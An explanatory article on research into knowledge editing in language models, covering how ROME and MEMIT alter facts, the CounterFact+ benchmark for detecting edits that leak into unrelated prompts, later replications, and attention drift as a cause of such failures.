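# Fazl Barez's work on knowledge editing and the detection of failed edits in language models

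## How a fact is edited in a language model and how side effects were first measured

Knowledge editing (or model editing) means changing what a trained language model outputs about one chosen fact by altering some of its weights, without retraining the whole model. It appeals to developers because training data contains errors, facts go out of date, and retraining is expensive. Specificity (or locality) is how well an edit leaves the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged.

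In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) asked whether the leading editing methods are as specific as the standard test suggested, and what a test would need to catch side effects that the standard one missed. Fazl Barez, the corresponding author, worked on the paper while affiliated with the Edinburgh Centre for Robotics, the University of Oxford and Apart Research, an AI safety research organisation.

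### Facts as next-token predictions

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. After "The Space Needle is located in the city of", a GPT model gives "Seattle" a high probability. In knowledge editing, a "fact" means a prediction like this one.

Knowledge-editing researchers write a fact as a triple $(s, r, o)$ of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). An edit keeps $s$ and $r$ and replaces the correct object $o^c$ with a new one, $o^*$. At a minimum, a successful edit makes the model give $o^*$ a higher probability than $o^c$ after a prompt that expresses $s$ and $r$. Triples have a direction, so editing the Space Needle's location does not change the model's answer to a prompt for a landmark in Seattle.

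### The MLP layer as a store of keys and values

A transformer, the kind of network behind these models, keeps a vector for each token and updates it layer by layer. In each layer an attention module brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a small feed-forward network, the MLP, processes each token's vector separately. Leaving out some normalisation, the MLP does two things to its input $x$:

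$$k = \sigma(W_{fc}\,x), \qquad m = W k$$

The matrix $W_{fc}$ and the nonlinearity $\sigma$ produce an intermediate vector $k$. A second matrix $W$ turns $k$ into the output $m$, which the model adds to the token's vector.

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed reading the feed-forward layers as a memory. They sampled 160 units in a 16-layer model and collected the training passages that activated each one most. Human annotators found at least one recognisable pattern for every unit, such as passages about TV shows or phrases ending in a range of times. In this reading, a unit detects a pattern (the key), and its attached column of weights pushes the output towards certain next words (the value).

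The editing methods use a coarser version. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treats the whole vector $k$ as the key and the whole matrix $W$ as the store. When the model reaches the last token of a subject's name, $k$ encodes the subject and $Wk$ encodes what the model has learned about it. Changing a fact then means changing $W$ so that one key returns a different value.

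### ROME, step by step

Meng and colleagues based their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), on this picture. ROME takes three steps to write one fact into one matrix $W$ in a middle layer.

To find the key, ROME runs the model on short texts that each start with a different random opening and end with the subject's name. It records the vector $k$ at the name's last token in each text. The key $k_*$ is the average of these vectors. ROME uses an average because the vector changes slightly with the text before the name, and the edit should work in any context.

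**Find the value.** The procedure next uses gradient descent to find an output vector $v_*$ that makes the model predict the new object, $o^*$. It substitutes a candidate vector for the MLP's output at the subject's last token and adjusts the candidate, without changing any weights yet. The loss has one term that rewards a high probability for $o^*$ and another that penalises any change in how the model continues "[subject] is a". The penalty is meant to ensure that editing a person's profession, for example, doesn't also stop the model from identifying the subject as a person.

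**Solve for the new matrix.** The new matrix $\hat W$ must satisfy $\hat W k_* = v_*$ exactly. Subject to that, it should disturb the existing pairs as little as possible. If $K$ collects the existing keys as columns and $V$ their values, this is a least-squares problem, minimising $\lVert \hat W K - V \rVert$ under one equality constraint, and it has a closed solution:

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - W k_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

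Here $C = KK^{\top}$ is the uncentered covariance of the keys, a table of how strongly each pair of coordinates is active together. Nobody knows the stored keys, so Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from the keys that a sample of Wikipedia text produces. A sample is enough because the overall scale of $C$ cancels out of the formula. The added term is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one, which gives the method its name. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives $Wk_* + (v_* - Wk_*) = v_*$, as required.

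The same formula gives the side effects. For any other key $k$, the output moves by

$$\hat W k - W k = \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k = \frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}\,(v_* - Wk_*)$$

So the edit shifts the value of every other key by the same displacement as the edited key's, scaled by a multiplier. The multiplier is 1 when $k = k_*$ and 0 when $k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k = 0$, which means the two keys are orthogonal after $C^{-1}$ reduces the weight of directions that ordinary text uses heavily. The edit is harmless only to keys whose multiplier is close to 0. If a subject's key has a multiplier of 0.3, 30% of the change made for Danielle Darrieux or the Space Needle is added to that subject's value.

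In *Knowledge in Superposition*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) computed this coefficient for pairs of facts in six model families, from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1. At every layer, the distribution had a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails, and the keys were closer to orthogonal in larger models. A single edit should therefore barely change most unrelated facts, though a few overlap with the edited fact much more. *BetaEdit* (2026) points out that the covariance matrix usually has full rank, so no edit direction avoids all the stored keys, and that the small unintended changes add up over many edits.

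In *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, Liu, Si and colleagues (2026) took a different measurement that is relevant when $k$ is almost $k_*$. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the average cosine similarity was about 0.04 between the keys of different subjects, but 0.88 to 0.92 between keys for the same subject in a statement, a question and an instruction. These are plain cosines, without the $C^{-1}$ in ROME's formula, so they don't translate directly into the coefficient above. Still, they fit the aim of ROME's averaging step, which is for something near the full displacement to appear wherever the edited subject's name turns up, whatever the rest of the prompt is about. Because the matrix $C$ protects other subjects' keys but not the edited subject's, the only safeguard in this case is the penalty on "[subject] is a".

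### Where to edit

Meng and colleagues chose the layer by causal tracing. They add noise to the subject's tokens so that the right answer becomes unlikely, then restore one internal state at a time to its clean value and measure how much of the answer's probability returns. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, restoring middle-layer states at the subject's last token had a strong effect, most of it through the MLPs. It was natural to infer that the facts are stored in those MLPs and should be edited there.

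The inference doesn't hold for individual facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues edited each of 652 facts that the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J completes correctly, at several layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in how well ROME's edits worked, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to 94.8%. ROME works well at layer 6 of GPT-J even for facts that tracing places elsewhere. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that has built up in others. If that is right, a successful edit is weak evidence about where the old fact was stored, and the old association may still be in the weights.

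### MEMIT and FT-L

ROME handles one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands with a method they named MEMIT. It gives up the exact constraint $\hat W k_* = v_*$ and instead minimises the total squared error over old and new pairs together. With the new keys as columns of $K_1$, and $R$ for the gap between the values they should return and the values they return now, the change to a matrix is

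$$\Delta = R\,K_1^{\top}\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1}$$

where $C_0$ is the covariance of existing keys times a constant that sets how much weight the old facts get. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes ROME and MEMIT as two versions of one objective, preserve the old and memorise the new, with memorisation a hard constraint in ROME and a soft one in MEMIT. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, 3 to 8 in GPT-J, each contributing a roughly equal share.

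FT-L, a much simpler baseline, trains a single layer by ordinary gradient descent until the model predicts the new object. An $L_\infty$ constraint limits how far any one weight can move from its starting value. FT-L uses no keys, values or covariance matrix, and only this constraint protects other facts.

### CounterFact and its two scores

Comparing these methods requires a set of edits and, for each edit, a set of facts that it should leave unchanged. An earlier question-answering benchmark, zsRE, paired each edit with one unrelated fact picked at random. Meng and colleagues found that this detected damage poorly, since an edit is most likely to cause unintended changes to closely related subjects. They built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 records that each specify a false statement to edit into the model. False statements are useful because the model gives them a low probability before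 the edit, so their appearance afterwards can be attributed to the edit.

The dataset's first entry concerns the French actress Danielle Darrieux. The prompt is "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is", the true object is French, and the edit changes it to English. Two paraphrase prompts test whether the change carries over to other wordings. Ten neighborhood prompts test specificity. They name other people for whom "French" is the correct answer and should stay so:

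- The mother tongue of Léon Blum is
- The native language of Montesquieu is
- Michel Rocard is a native speaker of

and seven more, three of them about the politician François Bayrou. The choice makes sense in light of ROME's formula, because other French public figures are the sort of subject whose keys one would expect to lie close to Darrieux's.

Two numbers summarise the answers. Write $P^*$ for the edited model's probabilities and $x_1, \dots, x_N$ for the neighborhood prompts. The Neighborhood Score is the share of prompts on which the correct object still beats the edited-in one:

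$$\mathrm{NS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[P^*(o^c \mid x_i) > P^*(o^* \mid x_i)\big]$$

The Neighborhood Magnitude is the average margin:

$$\mathrm{NM} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(P^*(o^c \mid x_i) - P^*(o^* \mid x_i)\big)$$

Higher is better for both. An unedited model scores below 100% on NS because it gets some of these facts wrong, so the relevant measure is the drop from the unedited model's score.

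### What the 2022 results seemed to show

Meng and colleagues ran 7,500 CounterFact edits on GPT-2 XL and 2,000 on GPT-J. The table gives NS next to the paraphrase score, the share of reworded prompts on which the model gives the new object a higher probability than the original one. MEND trains a separate network to predict the weight changes.

| Editor | NS, GPT-2 XL | Paraphrase, GPT-2 XL | NS, GPT-J | Paraphrase, GPT-J |
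|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1% | 24.7% | 83.0% | 18.6% |
| Fine-tuning, no cap | 40.4% | 87.9% | 10.3% | 96.6% |
| FT-L | 70.3% | 48.7% | 78.6% | 47.9% |
| MEND | 37.9% | 65.4% | 53.9% | 53.6% |
| ROME | 75.4% | 96.4% | 78.9% | 99.1% |

They concluded that ROME achieves both generalisation and specificity, while every other method they tried fails on at least one. In one example, they edited the model to say that Pierre Curie's field was medicine, then gave it a prompt about another physicist, Robert Millikan. The model edited with MEND gave his field as medicine too, while the one edited with ROME still gave astronomy. The MEMIT paper reported similar success at scale. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, NS was 73.7%, compared with 83.5% for the unedited model and 50.2% for ROME applied 10,000 times in a row.

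On these prompts the conclusion was fair, though ROME's lead over FT-L in specificity was small on GPT-2 XL and within the margin of error on GPT-J. ROME's paraphrase score set it apart. Fifteen volunteers also compared texts from models edited with ROME and with FT-L, and tended to find ROME's more consistent with the new fact but somewhat less fluent. Meng and colleagues took the lower fluency ratings as a sign of a loss that wasn't reflected in their other metrics.

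NS and NM look at two tokens only. Take an invented case in which the unedited model, asked for Montesquieu's native language, gives French 40%, English 10%, Latin 30% and Breton 20%, and the edited model gives French 40%, English 10%, Latin 5% and Breton 45%. Both scores come out exactly as before the edit, although a quarter of the probability has moved. The usual way to compare whole distributions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

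$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{w} P(w)\,\log\frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}$$

The sum runs over every token $w$ in the vocabulary. It is zero when $P$ and $Q$ agree everywhere and positive otherwise, and swapping $P$ and $Q$ generally changes the result. In the invented case, with the unedited model as $P$, the edited one as $Q$ and natural logarithms, the sum is about 0.38. ROME uses a KL divergence as the penalty in its search for $v_*$. The 2023 paper based a specificity metric, Neighborhood KL divergence, on the same quantity.

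None of the ten neighborhood prompts in the first entry mentions Danielle Darrieux, so they test the edit only on other people's keys, where ROME's formula predicts a small shift. They don't test what happens when her name appears earlier in the same text. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues built CounterFact+ to cover that case.

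## The 2023 benchmark: testing an edit with the edited fact in the prompt

The benchmark began as a weekend project. In November 2022, Esben Kran, Neel Nanda and Apart Research hosted a hackathon on interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. The event's page, Apart Research's *The Interpretability Hackathon*, lists an entry called "Model editing hazards at the example of ROME", by Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and Jochem Hölscher. They used ROME to make a model place the Louvre in Rome, then gave it text that mentioned the museum only in passing. The model completed "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from" with "Rome".

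They called these "loud facts", meaning that an edited fact shows up in responses to unrelated prompts that mention its subject. The edit also failed to carry over to a fact it implied, since the model placed the Louvre in Rome but not in Italy. Fine-tuning seemed to produce loud facts too, though less often. The team proposed a harder specificity test that would expose the problem, but left measuring it for later.

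Nanda, an interpretability researcher who judged the entries with Kran, called the project "a clever minimal example of finding a hole in the ROME paper's metrics". Nanda wasn't surprised, reasoning that it should be much easier to make a model do one task in one specific way, and break it elsewhere, than to edit a fact cleanly. Nanda added that ROME's metrics were still better than those in other papers.

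Barez helped to organise the hackathon but wasn't on the team. The paper that followed lists Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and Barez as equal contributors, with Kran and Ioannis Konstas as the other authors, and its acknowledgements credit Hölscher with work on the early experiments. So the hackathon team gets credit for discovering loud facts and for the idea of a harder test, while the paper's five authors share credit for the finished benchmark, the new metric and the published measurements.

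### Two gaps in CounterFact

The paper starts from a similar example. After a ROME edit that moves the Louvre to Rome, GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters) completes "Obama was born in" with "Rome" if the prompt mentions the Louvre first. In another example, mentioning the Louvre raises the model's scores for words related to Rome, such as "Vatican". The highest score among the candidate next words also rises a lot. If ROME had only swapped one city for another, the new answer should score about as high as the old one did.

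CounterFact can't detect either effect, because its neighborhood prompts never mention the Louvre, and a jump in "Vatican" changes neither NS nor NM.

CounterFact+ closes the first gap by putting the edited statement before every neighborhood prompt. For the Darrieux edit, all ten prompts now open with "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English." The original prompt, such as the one about Montesquieu's native language, follows unchanged. The correct answer is still French, and NS and NM are calculated as before.

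Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues call the benchmark dynamic because the text of each test prompt depends on the edit. CounterFact also chooses its neighborhood prompts to suit the edit, but it doesn't change their text. In CounterFact+, changing Darrieux's language to Spanish instead of English would produce ten different prompts. "Dynamic" slightly overstates this, since the rule for building prompts is fixed and doesn't search for ones on which a particular edit fails. But the rule can turn any CounterFact record into a harder test without new data.

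### Neighborhood KL divergence

For the second gap, the paper adds a metric that covers the whole vocabulary. Neighborhood KL divergence (NKL) is the KL divergence between the unedited model's next-token distribution $P$ and the edited model's $P^*$ on the same neighborhood prompt,

$$\mathrm{NKL} = \sum_{w} P(w)\,\log\frac{P(w)}{P^*(w)}$$

averaged over all the prompts. Lower is better.

Suppose the edit changes the Louvre's location to Rome, and a test prompt is about the location of another Paris landmark. The numbers below are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

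| Next token | Before the edit | After the edit | Contribution to NKL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Rome | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Vatican | 0.05 | 0.45 | −0.11 |
| All others together | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.66 |

"Paris" has a probability 0.25 higher than "Rome" both before and after, so NS and NM don't change. NKL is about 0.55 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), assuming the probabilities of the other tokens all shrink by the same factor. If they shrink unevenly, NKL is higher.

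Almost all of the 0.55 comes from the tokens that lost probability. "Vatican" makes a small negative contribution, because the formula weights each token by its probability before the edit. NKL therefore shows that the distribution has changed, but finding where the probability went still requires looking at the individual tokens.

### Results

Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues tested ROME and FT-L on GPT-2 medium, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and MEMIT on the two larger models. They made one edit at a time, including with MEMIT. For each mean they computed a 99% confidence interval by bootstrapping, which means drawing 1,000 new samples from the results and seeing how much the mean varies. The intervals for NS reach only about 0.006 to either side, so chance in the sample of prompts can't explain the differences below. These are the Neighborhood Scores for GPT-J:

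| Editor | CounterFact | CounterFact+ | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| FT-L | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| ROME | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| MEMIT | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.42 |

The three editors score close together on CounterFact, with MEMIT slightly ahead, but on CounterFact+ FT-L leads clearly and ROME comes last. ROME did even worse on GPT-2 XL, where its score fell from 0.76 on CounterFact to 0.14 on CounterFact+. With the edited statement before the prompt, the model gave the edited-in answer a higher probability than the correct one on about 86% of prompts about *other* subjects. The wrong answer's probability was higher by 38 percentage points on average (NM = −0.38).

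FT-L's lead is weaker evidence in its favour than it appears in the table, because an editor that did nothing would score 0.63 and come first. Weak edits score well on specificity, and Meng and colleagues found that FT-L's edits carry over to far fewer reworded prompts than ROME's. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues make the same reservation and don't recommend FT-L as a replacement. FT-L also doesn't lead in every comparison. On GPT-2 XL, MEMIT has a slightly lower NKL than FT-L even on CounterFact+, and the two confidence intervals don't overlap.

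On GPT-2 XL with the ordinary CounterFact prompts, FT-L's NKL is nearly five times ROME's. When the edited statement is placed before the prompt, ROME's NKL rises 22-fold and FT-L's rises by only a third. FT-L seems to disturb the model a little on every prompt, while ROME disturbs it mostly when the edited subject appears. This is expected from ROME's formula, which applies close to the full change wherever the subject's name appears.

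The drop appears in all three models. ROME's score on CounterFact+ rises with model size, from 0.11 to 0.14 to 0.33, but the unedited models' scores rise too, from 0.46 to 0.52 to 0.63. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues therefore leave open whether the problem would disappear in very large models.

### How much of the drop comes from the edit

The unedited GPT-J also loses 0.20 on CounterFact+, which no edit can have caused. The added sentence is false and contains the wrong answer, which may be enough to make the model favour that answer. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues suggest the cause is recency bias, a known tendency of language models to favour answers that appear late in the prompt.

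Later experiments support this kind of explanation. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) put a short context in front of factual questions and measured how token probabilities changed in GPT-2 XL and four Llama models. Tokens from the context became more probable even when the context was a single random word. Their probabilities were usually very low at first and could rise by a factor of 10 to 100. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones. One of the prompts, which closely resembles a CounterFact+ prompt, has the statement that the capital of Germany is Moscow, followed by a question about the capital of Nigeria.

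Niu and colleagues also found that a related context can make the right answer more likely by showing what kind of answer the prompt calls for. Without context, Llama-3.1-8B continued a prompt about the language people speak in Argentina with words like "love" and "football". After a sentence about Russian, it shifted to "Spanish". This may explain why, in the 2023 results, the unedited GPT-J gets fewer prompts right on CounterFact+ but its average margin rises from 0.07 to 0.11. The added sentence probably widens the margin on prompts the model still gets right, while causing it to get others wrong.

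A fair comparison is therefore between the edited model's drop in score and the unedited model's. On GPT-J, ROME's score falls by 0.46 and the unedited model's by 0.20, so the prompt alone doesn't account for 0.26 of ROME's drop. The corresponding figure is 0.22 for MEMIT and 0.05 for FT-L. On GPT-2 XL, it is 0.36 for ROME, 0.19 for MEMIT and 0.07 for FT-L. The main finding still holds after this correction, but the effect is much smaller than in the raw scores.

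Subtraction is a rough correction because it assumes that the added sentence affects an edited model as much as an unedited one. The effect could be weaker in the edited model, because the sentence about Darrieux contradicts the unedited model's weights but matches the edited model's, and Niu and colleagues found that true statements distract less. In that case, subtraction understates the edit's contribution. But the edit could also make the model more responsive to the sentence, and then the remaining 0.26 would reflect both the edit's direct effect and this greater responsiveness.

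NKL is less vulnerable to this problem because it compares the edited and unedited models on the same prompt, so any effect the false sentence has on both cancels out. For FT-L on GPT-2 medium, NKL is the same with and without the added sentence, so the sentence alone evidently doesn't raise it. ROME's NKL on that model rises about 16-fold when the sentence is added.

A control prompt that mentions the edited subject neutrally would separate the causes more cleanly. One example is "Danielle Darrieux was an actress. The native language of Montesquieu is", which names the subject but doesn't contain the word "English", so the model could not copy the word from the prompt. If "English" still gained probability in the edited model but not in the unedited one, the edit would have to be the cause. A second control could keep the word "English" and change the name, by falsely giving English as someone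 else's mother tongue. This would show how much a false sentence unrelated to the edit affects the edited model's predictions.

The hackathon prompt "Louvre is cool" was a neutral mention of this sort, but it was hand-picked, as are the Louvre prompts in the paper. The 2023 evidence is therefore strong when the edited statement comes first, but anecdotal when the prompt merely mentions the subject. The case the benchmark tests is still realistic, because a model with a successful edit will state the new fact when it writes about Darrieux, and that sentence will then be part of the context for the rest of the text.

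### The scale of the published NKL values

The NKL values in the paper are tiny. The mean for ROME on GPT-J with CounterFact+ is 0.000018. The paper's other results rule out the usual reading of such a small value, which is that the edited and unedited models are almost indistinguishable.

On the same prompts, the mean NM is 0.11 for the unedited model and −0.12 for the model edited with ROME, a shift of 0.23. NM is the difference between two probabilities, so it can't shift by more than the total change in probability over all tokens, $\sum_w |P(w) - P^*(w)|$. Pinsker's inequality then sets a minimum for the KL divergence:

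$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, P^*) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\sum_w |P(w) - P^*(w)|\Big)^2$$

Because squaring is convex, the same bound holds for averages over many prompts. The mean divergence must be at least $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.23)^2$, or about 0.026 nats, but the published value is roughly 1,500 times smaller.

A likely cause is that the code averaged over the vocabulary where the formula calls for a sum. GPT-2 and GPT-J have a vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens, so this would make every value about 50,000 times too small. It is an easy mistake to make in PyTorch, the software library that the project's code uses. The documentation of PyTorch's *KLDivLoss* includes a warning that the function's default setting, "mean", doesn't return the true KL divergence, because it averages over every element. Multiplying the published values by 50,000 gives plausible numbers:

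| Model and editor | CounterFact, published (millionths) | CounterFact+, published (millionths) | CounterFact+, rescaled (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, FT-L | 7.2 | 9.5 | 0.48 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 1.5 | 33 | 1.65 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 0.29 | 9.0 | 0.45 |
| GPT-J, FT-L | 3.2 | 5.2 | 0.26 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 3.5 | 18 | 0.90 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 0.92 | 9.9 | 0.50 |

A divergence of 0.90 nats is large. It means the edit makes tokens drawn from the unedited model's predictions about 2.5 times less probable, on a geometric average.

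The mismatch follows from the published figures, but the explanation for it is an inference, and the paper doesn't discuss the scale. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) released the evaluation scripts for *Detecting Edit Failures in LLMs* as a fork of the MEMIT code, and the line that computes the divergence would show whether the explanation is right. If it is, the paper's conclusions still hold, because dividing every value by the same number changes neither the ranking of editors within a model nor the ratio between the two benchmarks. However, the absolute values are not a sound basis for comparison with KL divergences from other studies, and a value of 0.000018 does not show that the edit did no harm.

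### Limits that the authors state

Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues see their reliance on manual inspection as the main weakness. They found loud facts by reading a model's outputs, then built a test for the failure they had seen. This process is slow and doesn't scale. Other kinds of failure may also need different prompts. To find subtler damage, they suggest red-teaming, in which testers look for inputs that make a model fail, as one option.

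CounterFact+ also measures only the next token after two short sentences. The authors didn't test dialogue, and they call for work on how edits affect the fluency and structure of longer texts. They also didn't make several edits at once. This limitation matters most for MEMIT, which Meng and colleagues designed to write thousands of facts together.

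## Later experiments: replication, causes inside the model and better metrics

The 2023 measurements came from one group, one dataset and three models, the largest with 6 billion parameters. Other researchers have since repeated the test and got almost identical numbers on the models also tested in the 2023 paper.

In *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024) put the edited statement before a question about a different subject, such as "Microsoft was founded by Steve Jobs. Who is the founder of Amazon?" Unedited GPT-J gave the correct answer a higher probability than the answer from the edit for 64.8% of prompts. This share fell to 32.6% after a ROME edit and 39.3% after a MEMIT edit. The corresponding figures in 2023 were 63%, 33% and 40%.

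### Does the problem shrink in larger models?

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) ran the test on newer and larger models in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*. They used 1,683 facts, half from CounterFact and half from a collection about popular Wikipedia entries, and used GPT-4 to remove test prompts whose answers the edit might reasonably change. Their Distract Neighborhood Score (DNS) is the Neighborhood Score measured with the edited statement before every prompt, as in CounterFact+. Each score comes from models with a single edit.

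| Model | Parameters | DNS, unedited | DNS, ROME | DNS, MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama | 1.1 billion | 56.0% | 47.1% | 32.6% |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 62.0% | 30.4% | 38.0% |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 64.3% | 52.2% | 30.6% |
| Llama 2 | 13 billion | 62.6% | 55.7% | 35.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | 20 billion | 58.3% | 8.8% | 16.2% |

In these later experiments, a model's family seems to matter more than its size. The largest model does worst, and among the three Llama-type models, ROME lowers scores by 7 to 12 points, with no trend from 1.1 to 13 billion parameters. This doesn't support the 2023 results, which tentatively suggested that larger models suffer less.

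The GPT-NeoX figures should be treated with some caution. Wang and colleagues ran ROME on that model with the same learning rate and layer number as on GPT-J, and the ordinary Neighborhood Score also fell by 8 points, so the edits may have been poorly suited to GPT-NeoX. At 20 billion parameters, the model is also small by 2026 standards, so the question remains open for the models most people use.

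The best evidence for a recent model comes from *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which reports failure rates, the share of prompts on which the edited-in answer beats the correct one. When the edited statement preceded the prompt, the rate on Qwen3.5-9B was 35.7% before any edit, 43.0% after ROME and 45.7% after MEMIT. The effect was much smaller than on GPT-J. But on Llama-3.1-8B, MEMIT raised the rate from 30.9% to 72.3%, so newer models can't be assumed to be immune.

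### Mentioning the subject without the false statement

Wang and colleagues also ran a Relation test, in which the model can't copy the wrong answer from its prompt. For example, after an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to New York, the prompt is "The color of Eiffel Tower is". This prompt doesn't contain "New York", which would be an absurd answer.

Unedited GPT-J prefers the correct answer to the edited-in one on 79.7% of these prompts. That share falls to 11.9% after a ROME edit and 25.8% after a MEMIT edit. After a ROME edit, the model assigns an average probability of 48.4% to the edited-in object and 3.3% to the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues found the same effect with questions like "When was Microsoft founded?", where GPT-J's score fell from 80.4% to 6.8% after ROME.

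The newer model, Qwen3.5-9B, does no better here. Ye and colleagues measured a failure rate of 6.3% before editing, 67.3% after ROME and 75.3% after MEMIT. The two tests also gave different results when Wang and colleagues tried a set of question-and-answer edits and recent facts on GPT-J. ROME lowered the DNS by less than 4 points but cut the Relation score from 68.2% to 18.8%. So wrong answers about the edited subject are the more consistent failure, and leakage into questions about other subjects varies a good deal with the model and the data.

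The first of these is unsurprising because ROME's formula applies nearly the full change wherever the subject's name appears. Ye and colleagues describe this as an ambiguity, since the same weight change fits both the intended rule (a new founder for Microsoft) and a much cruder one (output "Steve Jobs" whenever Microsoft appears), and the editing objective doesn't distinguish between them.

Neither test quite covers the hackathon prompt, which mentioned the Louvre neutrally and then asked about Obama. The DNS asks about other subjects but keeps the false statement, and the Relation test, which removes that statement, asks about the edited subject.

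Wang and colleagues also tested how far the leakage extends by putting the edited statement in front of questions from PIQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday physical reasoning. After editing with ROME, accuracy stayed at about 74% for GPT-J and about 79% for Llama 3, but fell by nearly 4 points for GPT-NeoX. The test is lenient because the object inserted by the edit isn't among the answer choices, but the results suggest that an edited fact leaks mostly where something like it could be an answer.

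### Attention drift

The formula doesn't explain why a change at the subject's name should affect the answer to a question about a different subject several words later. The attention modules have to carry the change to that later position. Each module contains several heads, and each head weights the earlier tokens to determine how much information to take from each.

Wang and colleagues traced the route in GPT-J with ROME edits. They ran the edited model on the DNS prompts and stored the outputs of its modules. Then they ran the unedited model on the same prompts and copied in the stored outputs for six neighbouring layers at a time. The full edit lowers the probability of the correct answer by 5.26 percentage points. Copying in six layers of MLP outputs near the edit produced up to 4.59 points of that. This was expected, because ROME edits an MLP. But copying in attention outputs at the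 last token of the prompt, in the middle and upper layers, produced up to 3.74 points, although ROME changes no attention weights at all. (The two figures overlap, since the attention modules pass on what the MLP wrote.)

They call the cause attention drift, meaning that after an edit, some attention heads give far too much weight to the edited subject. Across prompts, drift correlated with the probability of the wrong answer, at 0.49 for the DNS prompts and 0.62 for the Relation prompts. The strongest single predictor on the DNS prompts was the extra weight that the most affected head in each layer put on the last token of the subject's name.

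Correlations like these could have another cause, so the reverse experiment is stronger evidence. Wang and colleagues ran the edited model but replaced its attention weights in ten consecutive layers with those of the unedited model. On the DNS prompts, the probability of the wrong answer fell by 54.0% and that of the correct answer rose by 28.6%. On the Relation prompts, the probability of the wrong answer fell by 89.6%, and the correct answer became about eight times as probable, though its probability had been very low. Attention drift is therefore a cause of the failures, at least in GPT-J with ROME. It isn't the only cause on the DNS prompts, where nearly half of the wrong answer's probability remained. Some of that is presumably due to copying from the prompt.

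Editing an MLP may produce drift because ROME searches for a value vector that makes the new object probable, and a vector can do this by drawing heavy attention from later heads. Wang and colleagues tested this on 100 edits to a GPT-2 model by preventing the search from exploiting the attention weights. In about half of the edits, the new object still reached a probability above 95%. For these easy facts, the specificity score with the edited statement placed before the prompt rose from 16.0% with ordinary ROME to 40.3%. For the hard ones it rose from 9.0% to 37.7%, but the share of successful edits fell from 98.4% to 71.4%.

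This implies a trade-off, because for many facts the drift is part of how the edit works. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) found the same by reversing edits in *One Mask to Rule Them All*. They trained a single mask that sets a fixed subset of the edited weights to zero, then tested it on edits that were not used in training. For ROME on GPT-2 XL, removing 10% of the edited layer's weights made the model prefer the original fact again in 82% of cases. On Qwen2.5 the figure was 68%, with 15% of the weights removed. They report that the mask works by removing excess attention in later layers, and that applying it before an edit lowers the edit's success rate from 98% to 38%. They conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress the old fact without erasing it, as Hase and colleagues had suspected in 2023.

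### What the remedies repair

Selective Attention Drift Restriction (SADR), the remedy that Wang and colleagues propose, adds a penalty to the search for the new value vector. It applies only to heads that give the subject's last token more weight than any head in the same layer did before the edit. For those heads, it penalises the KL divergence between the old and new attention weights. These are the results for ROME on GPT-J:

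| Measure | Unedited | ROME | ROME with SADR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase score | 17.7% | 99.6% | 96.4% |
| Mean probability of the new object on paraphrases | 0.4% | 76.9% | 53.7% |
| Neighborhood Score | 82.4% | 80.3% | 80.9% |
| DNS | 62.0% | 30.4% | 49.4% |
| Relation score | 79.7% | 11.9% | 27.8% |

SADR recovers about 60% of the lost DNS but less than a quarter of the lost Relation score. It also weakens the edit itself. On paraphrases, the usual score drops by only 3 points, but the new fact's average probability drops by 23 points. With MEMIT on GPT-NeoX, SADR barely helps, raising the DNS from 16.2% to 18.5%.

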